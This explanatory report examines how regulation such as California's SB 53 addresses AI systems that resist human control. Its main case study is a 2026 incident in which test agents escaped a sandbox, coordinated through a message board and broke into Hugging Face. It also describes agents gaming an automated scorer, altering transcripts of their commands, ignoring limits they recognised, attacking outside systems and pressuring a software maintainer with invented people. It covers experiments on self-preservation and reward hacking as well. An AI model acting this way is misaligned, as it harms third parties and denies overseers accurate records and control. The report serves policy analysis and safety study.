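# Regulatory limits and transparency requirements for AI systems that resist human control

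## What it means for an AI system to resist control, and what a rule can do about it

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task over many steps with software tools. It may search files, write and run code, send messages or make purchases, often with nobody watching between the instruction and the result. Agents sometimes work around restrictions, give false accounts of what they did, or interfere with an attempt to stop them, when neither their developers nor their users wanted this. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere have started to write rules relevant to such cases. These rules mainly limit what a system may do, require disclosure, and require records that link an action to a system and a responsible party.

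### Misalignment, resistance and loss of control

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. During training, a program adjusts huge numbers of internal connections until the model's outputs score well on examples and tasks that the developers chose. The developers cannot fully predict what the trained model will do in a new setting. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.

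The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two ways a model can end up with a goal its developer did not intend. Goal misspecification means the developer rewarded an imperfect stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment, feedback on answers made models better at convincing human evaluators but did not make their answers more accurate. Goal misgeneralisation means the model learned the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In a related failure, reward hacking, the model finds a loophole that earns a high score without doing the work.

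An AI system resists control when it works around restrictions, deceives its overseers or interferes with attempts to correct or stop it. This definition leaves the cause open because different causes can produce the same behaviour. An agent may resist because it has a goal that correction would defeat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that staying in operation helps with almost any final goal, so a sufficiently goal-directed system would tend to avoid shutdown. An agent may also break a restriction just because the restriction prevents it from finishing its task. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls talk of "rogue" agents an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but counts three major incidents by early September 2026 in which agents escaped the software enclosures meant to contain them.

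Even in a laboratory, it is hard to tell which cause explains a model's behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines an experiment that put 16 major models into scenarios where they faced shutdown. Models acted to preserve themselves, but some reasoned about what was good for the organisation rather than for themselves, and the only way to keep the goal in the scenario was harmful. The experiment may therefore have measured problem-solving rather than self-preservation.

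The distinction hardly matters to a lawmaker drafting a prohibition, since the owner of a damaged computer suffers the same loss either way, but it matters a good deal for the remedy. If an agent broke a rule as a by-product of doing its task, its developer can often fix the problem by narrowing its access or describing the task better. An agent protecting a goal may behave well while people test the fix and then look for a way around it.

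The larger danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Published definitions differ in how severe a case must be. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that ran uncontrolled in a company's network for a weekend might meet the EU definition but would fall far short of the report's. A scheme by Stix and others, which Uuk and colleagues summarise, covers this range with three grades: "deviation" for mild cases that are easily interrupted, "bounded" loss of control for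 severe cases that people can still interrupt, and "strict" loss of control for severe cases that they cannot.

People can also lose control passively, by handing over more and more decisions until they can no longer follow them. This can happen without any system resisting, and rules about restrictions and shutdown do little about it.

### How a legal text is supposed to change what a system does

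An operational limit is a rule on what a system may do, where it may run, how capable it may become or when someone must stop it. For example, a regulator might write a rule that agents under test may not reach the open internet. Someone at the developer works out which projects the rule covers, and engineers turn it into settings that control which addresses the test machines can contact, which accounts the agent can use and which commands need a person's approval. When the agent attempts a forbidden connection, the settings block it, and ideally an alarm goes to a person who can halt the run. Only the settings constrain the agent directly, so a mistake in translating the rule into settings has the same effect as a gap in the law.

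The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the features of an agent's surroundings that such settings can govern into access, permissions and criticality. Access means the channels through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or rented computing power. Permissions are the actions it is authorised to take, such as running code or moving money. Criticality is the importance of whatever it is connected to, which is high for a power grid.

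A transparency duty requires a developer to disclose plans, test results, risks or incidents to a regulator or the public. It affects the AI system indirectly. The developer has to look for problems, write down what it finds and hand it over. Somebody then has to read the disclosure, understand it and act on it. For example, a regulator might order a change, a customer might decline to buy, or a rival firm might check its own product for the same flaw. An engineer alters the model or its surroundings only after these steps. A company that expects to publish its test results may take more care beforehand, but it can still disclose only what it has found.

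Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records what an AI system did, which system did it, and who is responsible for that system. The law requires logs and identifiers, and the companies that build or run the agent configure them, preferably where the agent cannot alter them. When harm occurs, an investigator uses these records to trace the damage to the agent and then to a company that can pay for the harm, repair it or face a penalty. The records can help stop harm as it happens only if someone reads them as they arrive.

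In all three cases, the law can bind companies and people but not the model itself, so a rule takes effect only through someone who can detect what the model is doing and act on it. Barrett and colleagues borrow an approach from safety-critical industries in which a system is safe while a controller keeps it within set constraints. To do that, the controller needs working sensors, working actuators and an accurate picture of the system. Delays or an inaccurate picture can cause a loss of control even when every component works as designed.

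Applied to law, the scheme has two levels. The regulator tries to steer the company, and the company tries to steer the model, and the regulator's main sensor is usually the company's own account. A worn brake does not conceal its wear. An agent that produces a false report of its work spoils the company's sensor first and the regulator's with it. (The framework of Barrett and colleagues covers simple arrangements with one controller; they leave groups of agents and self-improving systems to later work.)

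### Four moments at which a rule can apply

Suppose that a company wants an agent to repair faults in software overnight.

*Before training*, the company decides to reward the agent whenever a repaired program passes its automated tests. A law could require the company to notify a regulator, write down the risks it foresees, or keep the training run below a ceiling on computation. A reviewer reading the plan might ask what happens if the agent changes the tests instead of the program. The plan is easy to change at this point because the agent hasn't been trained, but that also means there is no agent to examine. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, want developers to design a system's supervision at the planning stage, and they cite a draft of the EU's Code of Practice that called for risk assessment "at the latest before starting a final training run".

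*Before internal use*, the company has a trained agent and wants to try it on the company's own code, months before any customer sees it. Internal use means a developer's use of a model inside the company, including models it never releases. A law that applies only from the point of sale misses this stage, but a broader one might require the company to test the agent, confine it to one set of files with no outside connection, and send the test results to a regulator. If the agent passes, how much that proves depends on whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

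*During operation*, in the third week, a repair requires a server that the agent has no permission to use. The agent finds an engineer's access key in an old file, uses it to finish the repair, and reports no problems in its morning summary. The engineers had closed the network but forgotten the key. Enforcing the limit now depends on a monitor that notices a login at an odd hour, and on a person on call who understands the alert and has the authority to stop the agent. If the server belongs to another firm, that firm may notice first.

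*After the incident*, the company has to establish what happened, tell the regulator and the server's owner, and fix the weakness that allowed it. Good records will show which agent used whose key and when. They probably will not show whether the agent was protecting a goal or taking the shortest route to passing a test, and the false summary is consistent with either explanation.

These moments also recur. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes a passenger who could take the wheel. If someone uses the car to carry only children, the plan fails even though the car hasn't changed. A company that moved its repair agent from test code to a hospital's live systems would likewise need to revisit the questions it answered before internal use.

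### Control and oversight

Many legal texts, including the EU AI Act, call for "human oversight" of AI. Manheim and Homewood reviewed how writers on management, engineering and AI use the words "oversight" and "control" and found them vague and often interchangeable, which lets a company claim oversight it does not have. They propose using "control" for operational measures that prevent failures, either beforehand or in real time. "Oversight" would cover work that happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and that detects failures, repairs them or changes incentives.

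In the example, the closed network and the engineer's power to stop the agent are forms of control. The regulator's reading of the plan and the incident report are forms of oversight. The tests before internal use are also oversight, because a test can reveal a weakness but someone must then fix it. Manheim and Homewood conclude that oversight can prevent a failure only where some means of control supports it.

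Controlling an AI system requires someone either to define in advance what it may do or to judge its actions as they happen. Engineers can define in advance what an engine's fuel injection pump should do because they know every situation it will meet, but nobody can list every situation a general-purpose agent will meet. Real-time judgement fails when the system acts too fast, when the reviewer is tired of alerts, or when nobody understands an action's consequences, which is common with changes to large codebases. Requiring a person to click "approve" may therefore add only the appearance of supervision.

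Oversight depends on detecting failures, but Manheim and Homewood say firms have reasons to hide them, or at least not to search hard for them. They still see value in examining failures after the fact, because it gives managers a reason to reduce risk in advance, keeps a company from repeating a mistake, and warns other firms. But they think it cannot prevent loss of control on its own.

Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often any method fails. Its logic implies that disclosure and records are forms of oversight, except when someone watches the records live. Only operational limits aim at control, and they depend on engineers being able to enforce them. Manheim and Homewood consider it far from clear that anyone can do that robustly for the most capable models.

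### How strong the evidence for loss of control is

How much of this burden a law should impose depends partly on how likely these systems are to escape control, and researchers disagree widely about that. In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published the most systematic attempt to grade the evidence. They read published accounts of how control might fail and identified eight properties that would help a system escape. They then chose 19 recent empirical studies and assessed whether each one measures the property it claims to measure, covers the whole of that property, and has a result that would hold outside the experiment.

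Three authors separately scored each pairing of study and property as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient, and settled differences by majority vote. They classed a study's evidence as speculative if it received any "insufficient" score. Otherwise, they classed it as weak if the scores were mostly cautionary and strong if they were mostly reasonable, for or against the property depending on the result. They then combined the studies into a judgement on each property and worked out how a stricter or more generous scorer would have judged it.

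| Property | Studies | Judgement | Stricter scoring | More generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself elsewhere) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
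| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

"Plausible" here rates the quality and direction of the evidence, not probability, so "weakly plausible" does not mean unlikely. Deception has the broadest support and is the only property that stays at least weakly plausible under strict scoring, though most of the experiments prompted or steered the models towards it. One study of reward hacking trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to cheat. A few of the models then rewrote the program that scored them, without being trained to do so. This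 happened in under one per cent of trials, and further training did not eliminate it. The two studies of replication contradict each other.

No study received a "reasonable" rating for whether its result would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties ever will, because a responsible researcher cannot let a model copy itself across the internet to see whether it can. A legislature that waits for strong real-world evidence may not get it until an accident happens.

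The paper's authors acknowledge that they picked studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. That bias should have pushed the verdict up, but it still came out as weak. Three of the six authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and this also makes the modest verdict more credible. Summerfield and others, whom the paper cites, raise a more basic objection. They compare research on scheming models to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much human-like intention into what they saw.

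The bigger limitation is that the search for studies ended in August 2025, and the systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. The paper's discussion cites later work but does not score it. The table therefore excludes everything from 2026, including the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face by agents under evaluation at OpenAI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February on evidence from before December 2025, reaches a compatible conclusion by different reasoning. Severe loss of control would require all three of sufficient capability, a propensity to use it against human control, and an environment that gives the system the opportunity. Systems at the time showed early signs of the capabilities, but not enough to cause such an outcome. In laboratories, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false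 statements about it, but they usually failed in basic ways or were easy to catch. Agents also lost track during long tasks. That last observation has dated quickly, because the same report estimates that the length of task an agent can handle doubles every seven months, which more than triples it in a year.

The two assessments seem to disagree about situational awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, while Uuk and colleagues rate the property weakly implausible. Much of the disagreement arises because Uuk and colleagues want proof that a model has knowledge of itself and has not merely memorised public test questions. That distinction matters less to a regulator reading a developer's test results, because a model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test makes the results less informative, however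 it does so.

In July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, found in a preliminary report that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", as the news outlet Rudaw reported. In September the panel published a brief on the July intrusion. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), presents the intrusion as a case in which a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment were present together in a real system rather than a laboratory. Those are nearly the three conditions of the February report, but people stopped the agents, so the episode was not a loss of control in that report's severe sense. According to the panel's summary page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief does not estimate the probability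 or timing of a severe case.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the intrusion was mainly a failure of corporate oversight, and that presenting it as a puzzle about model goals draws attention away from ordinary corporate liability. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose framing they reject, partly agrees with them, since it names neglected basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. They differ over what would remain once a company had fixed its security. If Tucker and colleagues are right, liability law and competent engineering would deal with most of the problem, but if the panel is right, limits that hold today's agents may fail against agents that can understand them and plan around them. An outsider would need to see the company's logs, settings and training records to judge between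 these readings.

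## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and what outsiders could know

For the July 2026 intrusion, outsiders saw some of those records, but only after several weeks and on OpenAI's terms. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when agents running on two of the models escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

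### What the agents did

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but let the agents reach one shared internal service from which they could install software packages. On 8 July agents found a way through that service to the open internet. They also used the service to leave notes that agents in other test runs could read.

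The best count of the agents comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They estimate that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

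The compromise of Hugging Face's servers lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that agents had used accounts on four other services.

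By 19 July agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on customer data.

### Why they did it

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of the tasks were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking as a primary driver. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI had let some of them use far more computing effort than its customers get.

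Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, so they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in gained the agents nothing, and they could have submitted the flag days earlier.

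In its first disclosure, OpenAI gave a simpler motive, that the models were trying to get the test solutions, and in its August account it still gives more weight to the search for ready-made answers. The difference matters to anyone relying on test results, because an agent that studies how its work will be judged can undermine the judging even if the company hides the answer key.

OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. In some training tasks, agents earned a reward after probing parts of the system that they were not supposed to touch, and such probing became more common as one run went on. OpenAI also trains models to work with other agents through an approved tool, and believes that the improvised message boards grew out of this training. Once on the board, agents took direction from one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but carried on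 after another agent posted "GO". A few refused and described the activity as unethical in their written reasoning. Of 533 agents already well established on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in.

OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its commercial products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. It also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but did not use it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

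The internal model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. On 21 July the company called it a "pre-release" model, but a week later said it was a research prototype that it had never meant to release. A law that applies only once a model is sold would therefore not have covered it. Outsiders still know little about how OpenAI trained and used the model, because the company redacted some of that information from the report by Wijk and colleagues.

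### Who knew what, and when

The victim and the authorities learned of the problem long after the first signs appeared inside OpenAI.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Authorities | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | No known warning | No known report | Nothing |
| 27 June | On-call staff trace an alert to the test and let it run | No known warning | No known report | Nothing |
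| 5–7 July | Security staff find the package service compromised, rebuild it and restart testing | No known warning | No known report | Nothing |
| 13 July | Unaware of the attack | Cuts off the intruder | No known report from OpenAI | Nothing |
| 16 July | Does not yet know that its own models did it | Knows that AI agents broke in, but not whose | Law enforcement has Hugging Face's report | Hugging Face's notice |
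| 21 July | Has connected its models to the attack | Has heard from OpenAI the day before | No known report from OpenAI to a regulator | OpenAI's role, in outline |
| 26 August | Has reconstructed most of the incident | Has published its own post-mortem | Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI | The scale, the causes and the missed warnings |

The warning from late May never reached the people who led the July response. OpenAI admits that these people did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' exchanges. The staff on call on 27 June knew about the board and had traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using it, but they advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

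A week later the agents' traffic knocked out the package service. Staff found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator-level control. They blocked the weaknesses they had identified and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had reached the internet again through a different weakness. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

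According to OpenAI, the only outside party it told anything before 16 July was JFrog, the vendor of the package service, which learned of a flaw in its product on 6 July. Hugging Face had to investigate without OpenAI's help. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but could not identify the model behind it. It had already reported a break-in by an unknown attacker to law enforcement, including the FBI according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

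On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had accessed its data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to files that agents had stored with an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The two credentials and the server name linked the attack to OpenAI a week after Hugging Face had ended it.

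The disclosure of 21 July left large gaps. Three days later, Booth (2026) listed some of them in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*: how long the agents had run, whether they had worked together, and what instructions they had received. The public learned about the message board from OpenAI's talk at a security conference on 5 August (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The decision to let the June run continue became public with the report of 26 August.

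According to Booth, OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident because the reporting thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were far too high to cover it. The EU AI Act has its own test for a serious incident.

In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve documents, Sabin reported. This was roughly a month after OpenAI's announcement.

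### The limit that failed and the records that survived

OpenAI set the operational limits on the agents itself, and Booth noted that no law governed the security of models in internal use. The company had isolated the agents from the internet and from each other, but both barriers failed at the shared package service. After the first breach, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about but kept the service connected, so agents could keep looking for others. It removed the service from the test environment only after it had linked its models to the attack.

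The record-keeping worked better. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, enough to reconstruct what happened inside its own systems. OpenAI had kept a copy of the message board and transcripts of the agents' runs, including their written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. They could often trace a message to the agent that wrote it and read its reasons for writing it. Hugging Face could not learn this from its own logs, so it depended on OpenAI for the explanation.

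Agents had altered some of these records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, at least one recorded command differs from the one that ran. The agents were developing a way to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found no reasoning about fooling people. The alterations the investigators found were small trials and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

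Many transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its work but were not confident that they would have caught any.

OpenAI also decided what the outsiders could examine. It set the review period at 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how the company had responded. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment but accepted free use of its models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. The investigators state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other developers from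 inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls during drafting.

The published account of how staff handled the May and June warnings therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements. As Platformer pointed out, nothing required the company to publish this much detail.

### Similar incidents in other tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

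AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not need to break out. It had not told them to leave outside parties alone. The activity began on 25 July, and a general security alert exposed it on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. OpenAI's evaluations had also lacked such monitoring.

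Anthropic has described four further incidents from its own testing, three of which it disclosed on 30 July. In each case, a contractor's configuration error had given the model internet access, although its instructions said it had none. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped once it recognised they were real.

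The fourth incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the relevant set, which staff found only while assembling material for METR. A company that keeps full records and intends to disclose incidents may therefore still not know about all the incidents in its records.

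The state inquiries that Sabin described in August concerned OpenAI and none of Anthropic's four incidents. The outside scrutiny Anthropic describes is a private agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. A public body was involved from the start only in the AISI case, because AISI, a testing institute, was running the test. Its role was to detect, contain and disclose the behaviour.

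### A loss-of-control warning or a failure of security

Security specialists support Tucker and colleagues' view of the intrusion as a corporate failure. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that software enclosures of this kind are notoriously insecure. Khlaaf added that an environment that could reach a package service was never truly sealed, whereas nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems. The timeline also fits this view well, since OpenAI had three warnings before the attack and was not running its monitors. OpenAI found that adding its commercial product's instructions and controls could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

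Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, saw the intrusion as a warning about control. He asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if OpenAI could not contain this one. The best evidence for this view is what happened after OpenAI's repair. Agents found another unknown flaw in the rebuilt service in about two days. Many then recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but attacked it anyway.

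Even after OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, it needed more than a week to find and stop every version of the internal model. It reported that the whole family was shut down by 23 July, but then found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

Khlaaf's explanation accounts for how the agents got out, and a physically disconnected test would probably have prevented the attack. But the explanation accounts less well for why so many agents used the opening as they did. Anthropic's experience suggests that the two questions need separate answers. In July the company described its incidents as closer to operational failures. It later re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger evidence that the systems were real, and the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to misalignment, but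 maintains that proper isolation would have prevented them.

Wijk and colleagues could not repeat the experiment on the model that led the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use the model either.

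## California's SB 53 and the incident it did not cover

California already had a law on severe AI risks when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its opening findings list loss of control as one of the Legislature's concerns, and it requires developers to report certain incidents to the state. The office that receives those reports took the position that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify.

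### Which developers and models it covers

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. A model qualifies if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, often called FLOP, to train it, according to the full text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The total includes later rounds of training as well as the original run. For example, a company might train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then use another 3 × 10^25 to teach it to use software tools. Neither stage exceeds the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does, so the law applies.

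A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, and SB 53 sets fines only for the large ones.

The definition depends on how much computation was used to train a model, so an unreleased model can qualify. The research model that ran most of the agents in the July intrusion would qualify if OpenAI used enough computation to train it. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

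### What developers must publish and report

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. The framework must cover, among other things, the capability thresholds the company watches for, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

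SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

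SB 53 leaves the content of the framework, including its thresholds and precautions, to the developer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Once a developer has published its framework, however, failing to follow it breaks the law.

When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. "Release" means making the model available to third parties, and giving an outside evaluator access does not count. A company that keeps a model in-house therefore does not have to publish a report on it.

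Large developers must separately send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

Developers must report any critical safety incident, as SB 53 defines it, to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's reporting form must ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office will publish anonymised,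 aggregated information about them once a year, starting in January 2027, so the public may learn that incidents happened but not which companies had them.

SB 53 does little to make AI agents' actions traceable. Developers must keep for five years any information they redact from published documents, but the law does not require them to keep logs of what their agents do. The transcripts and message board that made it possible to reconstruct the July intrusion were records OpenAI kept for its own reasons.

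Only the attorney general can sue for a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Lawmakers reduced it from $10 million late in the process.

### Protection for employees who speak up

The state relies on companies' own accounts, so employees who know an account is wrong are an important check. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent them from making these reports.

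An employee who sues must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee even without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

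Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection, including one that removed contractors. Eligibility also depends on an employee's job, which leaves out many who might be the first to notice a problem. In June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI traced a security alert to agents using an improvised message board. If one of those staff had wanted to warn the state, SB 53's special protection would have depended on whether assessing such risks was part of that person's job. An older section of California's labour code still protects other employees who report lawbreaking, but it is of limited use when the worrying behaviour is legal.

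### The case for "trust but verify"

California adopted this design after Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose work led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify.'" The following month, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, expanded SB 53 to reflect that approach.

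The fullest account of the reasoning comes from Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Lawmakers face what they call an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, people may suffer harm that a rule could have prevented. Companies hold most of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies check the companies' claims. Over time the disclosures give lawmakers a better basis for deciding whether stricter rules are necessary and what those rules should contain. (Two members of the writing group have since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and to Anthropic, so the report's contributors include people with a stake in the system it describes.)

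Disclosure also makes developers' safety promises legally binding. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments to test their models for severe risks, and Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to write those commitments into law. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment risks only its reputation, but a large developer that ignores its published framework can face a lawsuit under SB 53.

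SB 53 is weakest on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text supports this criticism. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives but has no power under SB 53 to inspect a model or examine a company's test records. Lawmakers considered independent audits starting in 2030 but dropped them, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough," as quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

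### Testing the July intrusion against the law

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares each with what is publicly known about the July intrusion.

| Kind of incident | Harm or risk required | Facts of the intrusion | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster; no reported injury | No |
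| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | On the natural reading, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Agents carried out a cyberattack on another company; no reported harm near that scale | No |
| People lose control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Agents escaped a closed test and attacked outside systems; no reported injury | No |
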